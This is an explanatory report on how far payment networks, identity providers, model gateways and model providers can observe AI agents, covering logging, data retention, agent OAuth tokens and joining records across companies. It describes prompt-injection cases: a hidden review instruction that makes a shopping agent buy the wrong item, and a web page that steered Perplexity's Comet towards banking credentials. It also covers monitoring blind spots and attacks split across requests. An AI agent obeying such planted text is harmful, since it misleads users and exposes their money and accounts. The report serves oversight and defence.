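# What payment networks, identity providers and model gateways can see of AI agents, and why their records are rarely joined

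## What observing an agent means, and who holds which record

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. The model proposes an action, such as opening a web page or placing an order, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job ends. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Companies use agents to write code, process insurance claims and answer customers, and a growing share of agents' actions has effects outside the conversation. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tools used by agents that edit files, run code or make financial transactions rose from 27% to 65%.

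Observing an agent means keeping a record of its actions or having access to a record that someone else keeps. An agent does much of its work on other companies' systems. It may get its model from one company, sign in through another, read the websites of several more and pay over a card network, and each of these companies keeps a record of its own part. A shopper who disputes a purchase may need these records combined, and so may a merchant deciding whether to serve an agent it has never met.

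### Events, traces and identifiers

A layer is a kind of service, such as payment networks or identity providers, that an agent's actions pass through and that can record them. An event is one recorded action, such as a model call, a sign-in, a web request or a payment. Designs differ in how much an event contains. *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends recording the tool's name, the full arguments passed to it, the output, the time and the result of any policy check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, keeps less: the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments, all cryptographically signed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text. It keeps the arguments private, but an investigator who has only the log can then check a guess at the arguments without being able to recover them from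 the hash.

A trace is the ordered record of all the events in one job. Building one from several companies' records requires a shared identifier, a value that appears in two companies' records and lets an investigator match them to the same agent or job. An order number does this between a shop and a courier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes what happens without one. The company that supplies the model has records of the model calls and the customer account behind them, and an outside authority that meets the agent online can observe its behaviour, but neither can connect the two alone. The paper proposes creating an identifier. The authority puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the agent passes the text to its model as it works. The authority then sends the model company the text and a narrow time window, and the company searches its logs for a match. The method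 works only if the company has those logs and agrees to search them.

Records of an agent can show who it is, what its principal permitted it to do, and what it did. A credential helps establish who the agent is, and a spending limit or a list of allowed tools sets out what it may do, but neither shows what it did. An agent with genuine credentials can stay within its permissions and still do something its principal never wanted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends a record that links the original request and the scope of permission to the tool call and the data it touched. Behavioural data are records of what an agent did over time. Ordinary monitoring tools collect some of this data, but *Auditable Agents* finds that they do not establish who was responsible for an action or whether anyone has since altered the record.

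How far a record can be trusted also depends on who wrote it. According to *Notarized Agents* (2026), every commercial product for observing agents places its monitoring in the agent, in the software that runs it or in the operator's own infrastructure, so the code that misbehaves also writes the trace. The paper proposes that the receiving party, such as the shop an agent buys from, sign the record instead. On that view, companies that had no part in building an agent often hold the most credible evidence about it.

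### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Discussion of how outsiders could access such records goes back largely to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which assessed three measures for finding out where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

The simplest is the agent identifier, a mark on an output showing that an agent was involved, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's software. Chan and colleagues leave open which outputs carry the mark, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is present. A mark that only shows the presence of an agent can't be used to match two companies' records to the same agent. They also suggest attaching an "agent card" that lists details such as the tools the agent can reach, the goals its user gave it and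 the companies behind it. In their example, a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, matches the identifier on the transactions to the card, and asks the deployer (the company that runs the agent for its users) to investigate or shut it down.

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually automatically, and flagging or stopping those that break a rule. It doesn't have to produce a lasting record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app filter that deletes harmful messages without keeping the chat, and they cite cloud providers that offered some customers language models without logging while still screening for abuse. A company that monitored an agent closely may therefore have no records to give investigators a month later.

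Activity logs are the lasting records of what an agent did. The deployer generally has access to everything its agent puts out, while the provider of a tool or service, such as a flight-booking site, has only the requests that reached it. Chan and colleagues expected deployers' logs to be better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour and tool providers' logs to be better for understanding the tool's effects. They noted that investigators might have to combine the logs of several agents. Most of their scheme centres on the deployer, which suits jobs the deployer can follow from end to end better than jobs whose outcome depends on what a shop, a bank or somebody else's agent did with the request.

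They did not recommend any of the three for immediate use. If agents take over people's errands, records of what agents do will also show what people do, and a government or company that collects them could use them for surveillance. They suggested limits such as releasing summary statistics instead of individual records, and giving access only on request and for a compelling reason. The concern is greater for pooling, which means combining records held by different organisations or computing a result from them jointly.

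### Where one company's view ends

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, addresses the boundary between organisations. It sorts deployments into three tiers according to the minimum common rules that bind any two agents dealing with each other.

- **Singular governance.** One organisation deploys every agent, as in an insurer's internal pipeline for processing claims, and can impose whatever logging it likes on the whole system.
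- **Federated governance.** Several organisations accept a shared set of rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediator. Sellers whose pricing agents compete on one online marketplace are an example. Each seller governs only its own agents.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure with no central authority. A personal assistant that checks its user in to flights on the open web works under these conditions, and common standards bind only those who choose to adopt them.

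Three gaps in the record appear when an agent acts outside a single organisation. The underlying condition is cross-organisational opacity, which means that each organisation's logs, identity systems and monitoring stop at its own boundary, and it cannot inspect the agent on the other side. Reid and colleagues class this as a risk factor, a circumstance that makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure. Two companies could trade through agents for years despite this opacity without coming to harm.

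The broken attribution chain and the population-scale monitoring gap are both failures in the strict sense. The attribution chain is broken when agents of different organisations have dealt with each other and nobody can join the records needed to reconstruct what happened. The monitoring gap occurs when a company can see everything its own agents do but misses a pattern that shows only across many companies' agents, such as rival pricing agents that all settle on higher prices without communicating.

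These two failures require different records. Repairing a broken attribution chain requires every company's events from one job, joined in the right order, whereas detecting a pattern across a population requires the same kind of event from many jobs, perhaps without names. A scheme that supplies one set of records may not help with the other failure, and commercial proposals for pooling records do not always specify which failure they are meant to address.

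Reid and colleagues infer these gaps mostly from how systems fit together, and they do not count incidents. As of mid-2026, the companies they consulted rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, and they limited customer-facing agents to narrow tasks. But customers' own agents had begun to appear at those companies' services, so a business may have to deal with an outside agent without having planned to.

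### A running shoe for under $120

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a running shoe under $120. The agent has placed legitimate orders at 500 merchants, but at the 501st, someone has hidden an instruction to buy a different item in a product review. The agent follows it and pays $118 for the wrong shoe. This hypothetical case combines two examples that Mehta uses separately in *Agentic commerce needs a trust layer no one owns*. Mehta is head of partnerships for AI and agentic commerce at Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants and is now part of Global Payments.

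The trick is a prompt injection, text that a model comes across while working and treats as an instruction. It is fairly common in practice. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a hidden instruction on a web page that made Perplexity's Comet agent go to its user's banking site to extract credentials.

A good many companies have a part in the shoe purchase:

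- the company that runs the agent and takes the shopper's request;
- a model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which runs the model and answers the calls to it;
- possibly a model gateway, software or a service that sits between an application and one or more model providers and forwards the calls;
- an identity provider, which checks who a user or agent is and issues the tokens (digital passes) that open other systems;
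- the merchant, and any company that screens traffic to the merchant's website, as Cloudflare does for many sites;
- the merchant's payment processor and bank;
- a payment network such as Visa or Mastercard, which carries payment messages between the merchant's bank and the payer's bank;
- the bank that issued the shopper's card.

One company may fill several of these roles. The 500 earlier orders also left records with 500 other merchants. Reid and colleagues list card payments by agents as an example of an open environment, although network rules for the payment itself bind the merchant's bank and the shopper's bank. A single errand can therefore move from a well-regulated environment to an unregulated one and back.

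The first two of the three questions reveal no problem with this purchase. The agent is the one the shopper engaged, and the $118 shoe it bought was within its permission to buy a running shoe under $120. Only comparing a record of what the agent did with what the shopper asked for would show that anything went wrong.

### The argument for a neutral party

Some companies in the business draw a strong conclusion from cases like this one. In its full form the argument has four steps:

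1. Each layer records one kind of event.
2. Judging an agent takes knowledge of its behaviour across many organisations.
3. The companies that hold the records compete, so they will not hand them to one another.
4. Therefore only a neutral party could assemble an agent's record, that is, a holder of pooled records that does not compete with the contributors and cannot use their data against them.

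Pico (2026), in *Insurance Without Telemetry Is Blind Underwriting*, sets out all four steps of the argument on behalf of AgentLair, a company that sells behavioural records of agents. Card networks record transactions, identity providers record sessions and model gateways record calls, but Pico writes that none of them can see across organisations. The article is about American Express, which began covering cardholders for registered agents' mistakes in April 2026. Pico imagines two agents with identical registration details. One has made 100,000 clean transactions at 80 merchants, and the other was registered the day before. An insurer with no behavioural history would have to charge the same for both.

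Pico gives several reasons for the third step. A merchant will not give data on agents to Visa, which has its own stake in how people pay. A model provider will not share traces with a competitor's gateway. An identity provider has records only of its own customers' agents. An earlier post by AgentLair (2026) adds that Microsoft could not build a cross-organisation record of agents' trustworthiness without attracting antitrust scrutiny. These are plausible guesses about how companies would behave, but Pico does not name a company that was asked for such records and refused.

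Mehta accepts the first two steps but then departs from the argument. He says the merchant's bank can confirm that a payment token is valid but never sees the prompt behind the order, while the platform that runs the model sees the reasoning but never the payment. He proposes an open standard modeled on HTTPS, the protocol that secures web pages. Everyone would use the same methods to identify an agent, record the shopper's instructions and revoke a compromised agent, while each company would keep its own fraud scoring private. No one would hold the combined record, so his account doesn't support the fourth step.

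Worldpay and AgentLair both have something to sell. Worldpay already scores agents across all the merchants it serves, which gives it a wider view than any single shop. An open identity standard would make those scores more useful and deny Visa or Mastercard a closed system of their own. AgentLair's interest is more obvious, since it proposes to be the neutral party. It compares its score to FICO, the credit score that American lenders use. It wants an agent to be able to ask how another has behaved before dealing with it. AgentLair's *Portable Reputation* describes a service that observes agents across organisations and issues a signed reputation token that any third party can verify. AgentLair's *After Agents Week* more modestly reports that the company had begun to accept data, a first design partner was connecting its systems, and the part that would answer questions about trust across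 organisations was still being designed.

AgentLair receives its data from the agents themselves, which stream their tool calls, timings and outcomes to it, and collects nothing from Visa, identity providers or gateways. It would therefore add a new record without joining the existing ones. The new record would also have the weakness that *Notarized Agents* points to, because it comes from the party under scrutiny. AgentLair's signature can show that nobody changed a report after it arrived, but not that the report was complete.

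The shoe purchase poses more of a problem for the second step than Mehta acknowledges. An investigator would find the error by comparing the request with the purchase, which requires the records of this one job from the agent's operator and the merchant. Mehta holds that the 501st order would stand out because the agent "behaved unlike itself", and that only someone who could see the other 500 merchants would notice. But the order was for an ordinary item at an ordinary price, and 500 clean purchases would have given the agent an excellent score at the time. History across merchants would help more in a case like Pico's, where an insurer has to tell an experienced agent from a newcomer, or if the same planted review had misled hundreds of agents and returns were mounting.

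The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in the fourth step, yet several proposals do without a central neutral holder. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has each organisation keep its own signed log, though its evidence so far comes from simulation. Reid and colleagues suggest an audit log that the participants build jointly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, responsible for keeping records coherent across organisations. That operator may well have a commercial stake in the outcome. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that the data lies with parties who do not share it. They ask for a common format for traces and also point to the cost of storing every model call and tool call.

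These designs rest on different beliefs about why the records remain separate. If the records lack a shared identifier, a technical standard might be enough, and the companies could go on competing. If the obstacle is cost, the remedy would be more selective logging. If companies refuse to share data because it would help a competitor, a common format would change little, and AgentLair's argument would be much harder to dismiss.

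## What model providers and model gateways record

Each time an agent's software needs a decision, it must send the model an account of the job so far. The model provider therefore receives more information about the job than a shop or a bank does, and a gateway handles the same text on the way. How much either company keeps depends on its contracts and on what it chooses to log.

### The parts of a model call

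Suppose a hotel group runs an agent that answers guests' emails, and a guest asks to move a booking from Friday to Saturday. The hotel's software, the application, sends the request to a model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. One step of that exchange has five parts.

| Part | In the hotel example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as "never refund more than one night" | The hotel's developers |
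| Conversation so far | The guest's email and the steps already taken | The application, from what the guest, the model and the tools have produced |
| Tool definitions | The name, purpose and inputs of each tool, such as one that changes a booking | The hotel's developers |
| Tool request | "Change booking", with the booking number and the new date | The model |
| Tool result | A confirmation or an error message | The application, after it has run the tool |

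The provider receives the first three parts together and returns the tool request in its response. It receives the result only in the next call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that, with Anthropic's models, the application reads the tool's name and arguments from the response, runs the operation, and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's answer and the result.

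Anthropic's interface doesn't carry the conversation over from one call to the next, so the application sends the whole conversation every time. By the tenth step, the provider has received the guest's email ten times, and the latest request contains most of the trace. Each response also includes an identifier, the model's name, the reason the model stopped and a count of tokens. Tokens are the short chunks of text by which providers measure and bill usage.

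Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, such as web search and code execution, so it has first-hand evidence of what those tools did. But the great majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves. For these, the provider sees the tool's description and whatever result the application returns, but not the code. If the hotel's booking tool also charged the guest's card, the provider would know only if the description or the result mentioned it.

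Much of what happens never reaches the provider. If the application changes the booking and then makes no further call, the provider has a record of the request for the change but not of whether it succeeded. Nor does it learn that the guest arrived on Saturday to find no room. If the hotel uses a cheaper model from another company to sort its incoming mail, the first provider receives at most that model's output. The application also writes the history it sends, so it can shorten or omit earlier steps. A gateway has the same gaps, except that it sees calls to the second model if the hotel routes them through it.

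### Anthropic's study of its own traffic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public account of what a provider can learn from these records. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, through which other companies' software calls Anthropic's Claude models. It also uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and parts of that analysis rest on samples of 500,000 sessions or turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops).

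Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it. For each API call, Claude read the tool request, the system prompt and the conversation up to that point, then scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant there would be no consequences if the action went wrong, and 10 meant there could be substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores, which they treat as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements.

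Most of the API actions were low-risk, and nearly half were software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. The estimates of human involvement are probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved. But an agent that looked independent may have had its work reviewed later by a person Anthropic could not see.

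The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the rate was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The researchers take this to mean that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. In a follow-up, Anthropic could also count the users, about 235,000 across some 400,000 sessions.

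The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests into one agent's session, so it analysed each tool call separately. The conversation history sent with each call was available to the classifier, but it had no access to what the agent did next or in other conversations. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a job from start to finish, but only within that one product, which people use overwhelmingly to write software.

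Two features of the study limit what such data can show about a particular agent. First, it leaves out groups of actions that involve too few calls or too few customers, which protects privacy but also means that odd behaviour at a single company would not appear. Second, the researchers often could not tell whether an action was real. They could not find out whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and they suspect that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

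### Three ordinary questions

A call that is harmless on its own can be part of a harmful sequence. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

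Suppose that on Monday an agent looks up known flaws in the payroll software a firm uses. On Wednesday, in a new conversation, it asks for a script that lets an administrator log in to a machine remotely. On Friday it asks what kinds of login are usually flagged by security products. IT departments regularly need all of this, so a filter that examined any one request alone would be right to allow it. Together, the requests look like preparation for an undetected break-in, but they don't prove malicious intent, because a tester the firm had hired to probe its defences might make the same requests in the same order.

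Whether anyone can read the three questions together depends on how the user sent them. If they all came from one account at a provider that keeps its logs, the account number links them. If the user spread them over three providers, each provider would have only one innocent-looking question, but a gateway that carried all three for the same customer could still see the sequence.

### What a gateway adds

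Gateways come in two main forms. A company can run one on its own machines, and that gateway covers only the company's own calls, whichever models they go to. A hosted gateway forwards calls for many customers. OpenRouter, a hosted gateway, supported more than 300 models from over 60 providers in 2025.

*State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. The researchers had no access to the text of prompts or answers. Their records gave the time of each request, the model and provider, the number of tokens, the delay, and whether the customer cancelled the request or used tool-calling features. They located customers by billing address.

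To find out what people used the models for, the study relied on a classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts and responses. The sample comes from customers who agreed to share data for a discount, so it may not represent other traffic. The classifier processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. Over the study period, the average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and programming requests often exceeded 20,000. At roughly four characters per token, 1,000 characters covers about 4% of a 6,000-token prompt. In an agent's call, that opening is likely to contain instructions or old conversation, while the latest tool result is at the end. The method can sort traffic by subject, but it would almost certainly miss a planted instruction.

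The data is very good for its purpose, which is to describe a market. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Models that work through a problem in steps before answering went from a negligible share to over 50%. Anthropic's models took more than 60% of what customers spent on programming for most of the period. Anthropic could not have calculated that figure from its own logs, because it depends on what customers paid its rivals.

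OpenRouter, like every gateway, doesn't record calls that go elsewhere. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that companies often run small models on their own hardware, so a fall in the use of small models on OpenRouter may not reflect their use overall. Similarly, a customer who sends two of the three suspicious questions through a gateway and the third straight to a provider splits the sequence again.

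### Who decides whether the text is kept

Many business customers do not want the provider to keep their text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines a zero-retention contract as one under which the provider does not retain prompts or responses once it has processed the request. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review and reporting because American law requires providers to report such material. Safety checks can still run under these contracts, but OpenAI's existing checks judged each interaction individually, so they would have passed all three of the questions above.

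In June 2026 Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required customers to let it keep their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says the rule overrode businesses' existing zero-retention agreements, including on other companies' cloud platforms. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in a risk report that it needed the records to catch attacks spread over several requests. It also expected the policy to be unpopular, and to hurt its business if competitors did not follow.

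On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI the text. The data stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. It planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Until outsiders can examine the design, it is unclear how well the system detects an attacker who spreads an attack over time.

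After customers pushed back, Anthropic introduced a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which promises them the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it.

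This episode complicates the argument for a neutral party, which rests on the claim that competition keeps records apart. Here, customers pressed the provider not to hold the text at all, and competition made it harder for the provider to refuse. A company that objects to Anthropic keeping its prompts for 30 days has little reason to welcome a third party that keeps them longer. Moving the record to the customer's side also makes investigation harder, because the business whose agent is under suspicion may hold the only copy. In that case, the log search that *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes would find nothing.

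Cloud platforms and gateways also affect what is retained. When a company uses Claude Code through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic refers it to those platforms' retention policies, because Anthropic's zero-retention terms for the product cover only its direct service. However, Anthropic applies its rules for the strongest models wherever those models are offered. OpenRouter lets a customer require zero retention for all its calls, for a group of models or for a single request, but the setting does not cover add-ons such as web search. If OpenRouter cannot establish a provider's policy, it assumes that the provider both keeps the data and trains on it. When a job passes through several models, one company can therefore keep its full text while another keeps nothing.

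### Counting the tools instead

Researchers can also learn what agents do from the tools that developers install for them. For *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The rise in "action" tools that Srikumar and Nguyen quote, from 27% to 65%, originally comes from this study.

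Stein sorts tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Claude did this sorting as well, and 14 human experts who each checked 100 tools agreed with it 81% of the time. Tools come in packages that the standard calls servers. Stein found 19,388 servers and could match 3,854 of them to monthly download counts.

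The 27% and 65% are shares of downloads, not of actions agents took. Stein also had to assume each installation of a package meant one use of every tool in it. If a developer installs a package with three tools for reading files and seven for changing them, the count of actions rises by seven even if the agent only reads. The data leave out packages already stored on a company's systems and those that run remotely. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than routine business use. The direction of the trend is more believable than its exact size. By the end of the period, agents had access to far more tools for acting on the world, and developers were choosing them.

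The figure is consistent with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, because the two measure different things. Stein's scheme counts editing a line of code as an action, even though a programmer can undo it in a second. Tools for this sort of software work made up 67% of those published in the study and 90% of package downloads. Payment tools are still a small share, but Stein counted 1,578 packages able to make payments in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025.

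Tool counts are useful for monitoring agents because they cover tools used with different model providers and don't require anyone's private logs. But they are becoming a weaker guide to what agents are for, as general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Installing a payment tool suggests what a company's agent will do. An agent could use a browser tool to read the news or to empty a bank account, and the download record would be the same in both cases.

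### Do providers keep their traces from a rival's gateway?

When a customer sends its calls through a model gateway, the gateway has them before the model provider does. Pico's claim that a provider will not share traces with a competitor's gateway gets this flow backwards. A provider can, however, refuse to serve customers who use a competitor's gateway, so the useful evidence is whether providers have done so.

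Palo Alto Networks, a security company, completed its purchase of the gateway company Portkey on 29 May 2026. NAND Research puts Portkey's traffic at trillions of tokens a month. Palo Alto Networks (2026) said in its announcement that the gateway would inspect all of a customer's AI traffic as it runs and work alongside the company's products for checking agents' identities and collecting technical measurements. The announcement mentions no objection from any model provider, but a press release would be unlikely to mention one. Palo Alto Networks also does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to sell models, so the purchase is a weak test of the claim. The purchase matters more as a way to join records without a neutral party, because a business that buys all three products lets one supplier see both which agent signed in and what it asked the model to do.

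Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is a harder case. Its users can choose among models from several providers, so it handles calls much as a gateway does. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. SpaceX had merged with the model provider xAI in February, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was already training a model jointly with Cursor. The sale closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November 2026 as the shutoff date.

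OpenAI pulled out after a rival bought a company that carries its traffic, which appears to fit Pico's prediction, but OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives other reasons. It says OpenAI cannot be confident that SpaceX will keep to its terms of service. It alleges that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel only within a limited period after a change of owner, and a more powerful model, Astra, was on its way. The statement does not mention traces, or what SpaceX might learn from seeing developers' requests.

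OpenAI's published reason may not be its real one, since it also had a commercial reason: its coding agent, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says the decision makes access to models a competitive tool. But IDC also notes that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, the codes that identify a customer to the provider. That would be a large gap if OpenAI's main aim had been to keep its models' work out of a SpaceX product.

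Other arrangements count against the claim more directly. Google makes models that compete with Claude, but it also offers Claude to its cloud customers, and Google's own retention policy governs Claude Code there. Contracts presumably limit what Google may do with the data, but Anthropic is evidently willing to let a rival carry its traffic on agreed terms. OpenRouter likewise forwards calls to dozens of providers that compete with one another. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Pico's, namely that a provider may cut off an intermediary if it distrusts the new owner. Direct sharing between model providers is a separate question that involves antitrust law.

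### The record of the shoe purchase

If the text survives, the model provider's log would be the best single piece of evidence about the $118 shoe. It would contain the shopper's request as the application passed it on, and the product review with its hidden instruction, because the agent had to send the page to the model to read it. The model's next response would contain the tool request to order the wrong item. The provider would not see the money move, as Mehta points out, but if the application made one more call to write the shopper a confirmation, the log would probably also contain the merchant's order number. The merchant has the same number, so it could be used to match the two companies' records, even though nobody designed it as a shared identifier.

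Several ordinary choices would prevent this. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider would have nothing to produce, and a provider with Anthropic's original rule would normally have deleted the text after 30 days. If the operator had used a second, cheaper model from another company to summarise reviews, the planted instruction might appear only in that company's logs. Gateway records like those in OpenRouter's study could show when the calls took place, which models answered them and that the agent used a tool, but not which shoe it bought. The provider may have handled all 500 earlier orders under the operator's account and still have no reliable way to tell which belonged to this shopper's agent.

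## What identity providers record

An agent usually needs a token from an identity provider before it can open a mailbox, a calendar or a customer account. The agent then presents the token directly to the mailbox or calendar service, so the identity provider has a good record of who obtained access but often none of what they did with it.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, handles agents through Entra Agent ID. Okta, Entra's main rival, sells several products for controlling agents.

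### From registration to token

Suppose an employee called Dana asks her company's scheduling agent to find a free hour next week. The agent needs to read her calendar. Microsoft and Okta both build on OAuth, a standard that lets software use part of someone's account without receiving their password.

In Entra, a developer first registers a blueprint, a template for a type of agent, and the blueprint creates an agent identity for each agent that will run. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has no credentials of its own, so the blueprint obtains tokens for it. An agent identity also cannot show Dana a consent screen, so an administrator approves permissions on the blueprint and the agent identities inherit them.

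Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* then describes an exchange of three tokens:

1. Dana signs in to the company's chat app. Entra gives the app a token that names her as the user and the blueprint as the recipient.
2. The app passes this token to the blueprint.
3. The blueprint proves its own identity to Entra, for example with a certificate, and specifies which agent identity will do the job. Entra returns a second token.
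4. The agent identity sends both tokens to Entra and asks for access to the calendar.
5. Entra checks that Dana's token names this blueprint and that the second token belongs to this agent. It then issues a third token, which the calendar service will accept.

The checks in the last step stop an agent from trading in a token that Dana obtained for some other service.

The third token identifies Dana as its subject, the agent as the actor and the calendar service as its audience, according to Microsoft's list of token contents. Its scope lists what the agent may do, such as reading calendars but not changing them. A sample token from Auth0, Okta's service for software developers, has much the same contents, including an expiry time after which the token stops working. Entra also supports refresh tokens, which let an agent obtain new access tokens in the background after the old ones expire,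 so it may act for Dana well after she has closed the app.

An agent that works alone, such as one that checks a server every night, skips Dana's part. In Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow*, the agent identity presents only the blueprint's token and receives a token that names no user. Microsoft also offers a third arrangement, in which the agent gets a user account. *Agent 365 Identity* says this account can have its own mailbox and a place in the company's organisation chart, but it cannot have a password.

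Agents can also pass work to each other, which makes the record harder to follow. An Entra agent identity can receive tokens as well as request them, so one agent can call another and present a token issued for that second agent. Auth0's sample token has room for only one actor. If the scheduling agent passed the job to a room-booking agent, a token of that form would name Dana and the room-booking agent but omit the scheduling agent. The identity provider might recover the missing step from its own log if it issued every token in the chain.

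### What a sign-in entry contains

Entra writes an entry to its sign-in log when a user or an agent obtains access. Microsoft's published log format has more than 90 fields, and the ones that matter most for an agent fall into six groups.

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who asked | User, application, whether it is an agent and of what type, and the agent's parent application |
| How they proved it | Type of credential, type of token presented, and whether a person took part |
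| Where they were | IP address (the internet address of the client), country, city, device and browser |
| What they wanted | Name and identifier of the service, and the organisation it belongs to |
| What Entra decided | Success or an error code, the access policies applied, and a risk level with reasons |
| Values for matching records | Time, session identifier, token identifier and a correlation identifier |

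The agent fields are new, and a company has to know to look for them. An agent may sign in for a user or for itself, so its entries can appear in any of Entra's four types of sign-in log, though Microsoft provides a filter for them. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that customers' existing alerts do not recognise the new values, so a security team could have a complete record of its agents' sign-ins and receive no warning about any of them.

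None of the fields describes what the agent did once it had access. In Dana's case, the entry would show that the scheduling agent got a token for her calendar at 10:02, but the entry would be the same whether the agent checked her appointments for one afternoon or copied a year of them.

### Following the token

The calendar service has its own log of what the agent did, so an investigator could combine the two logs. This is often difficult because, as Microsoft acknowledges, most application logs identify only the user's account and not the session. If Dana and her agent both changed appointments that morning, such a log would show all the changes as Dana's.

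Microsoft has solved part of this problem for its own products. Entra puts a session identifier and a token identifier in its tokens, and Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, copies them into its log. Customers can use these shared identifiers to trace a token well beyond the sign-in. Microsoft describes how an investigator can start from one suspicious sign-in and find every message that the same session moved or deleted. Pico's description of identity providers as companies that record sessions is too narrow for a provider that also runs the mailbox.

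If an outside service that accepts Entra's tokens chose to store the same identifiers, anyone who obtained both logs could match its records to Entra's. Even Microsoft's own logs of calls to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 data, do not separate agents from other users and applications. Microsoft tells customers to identify the agents by joining these logs with the sign-in log.

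### Agents that look like people

All of this applies only if someone registered the agent, and many people instead let an agent use their own account. In IT Brew's *AI agent data access has risk potential*, Dominik Angerer, chief executive of the software company Storyblok, says that most people he knows do this, and "suddenly the agent has the same rights as the user". This is one executive's impression, but it is plausible because sharing an account takes no effort, while registering an agent requires an administrator.

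In these cases the identity provider's log is accurate but misleading. Dana signed in from her own laptop, and the agent then worked inside her session. The entry doesn't show the agent because the agent never interacted with Entra. Long-lived API keys cause a similar problem. Many services let a customer create a key that works until someone cancels it. An agent that uses Dana's key goes straight to the service, so the identity provider may have no entry, and the service attributes the activity to Dana.

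Okta is trying to bring such agents back under the identity provider's control. SC Media's *Okta* describes a demonstration at the company's September 2026 conference. A director of product marketing first gave Claude Code access to her Atlassian, GitHub and Slack accounts by logging in to each one. She then repeated the task with Okta's Agent SSO, which made the connections when she logged in to Claude Code and let her company's security team monitor the agent's logins. Okta has also announced a tool that searches employees' devices for unregistered agents. Both products depend on an employer that can set rules for its staff, and nobody has that role for a shopper at home.

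### Records of what the agent did

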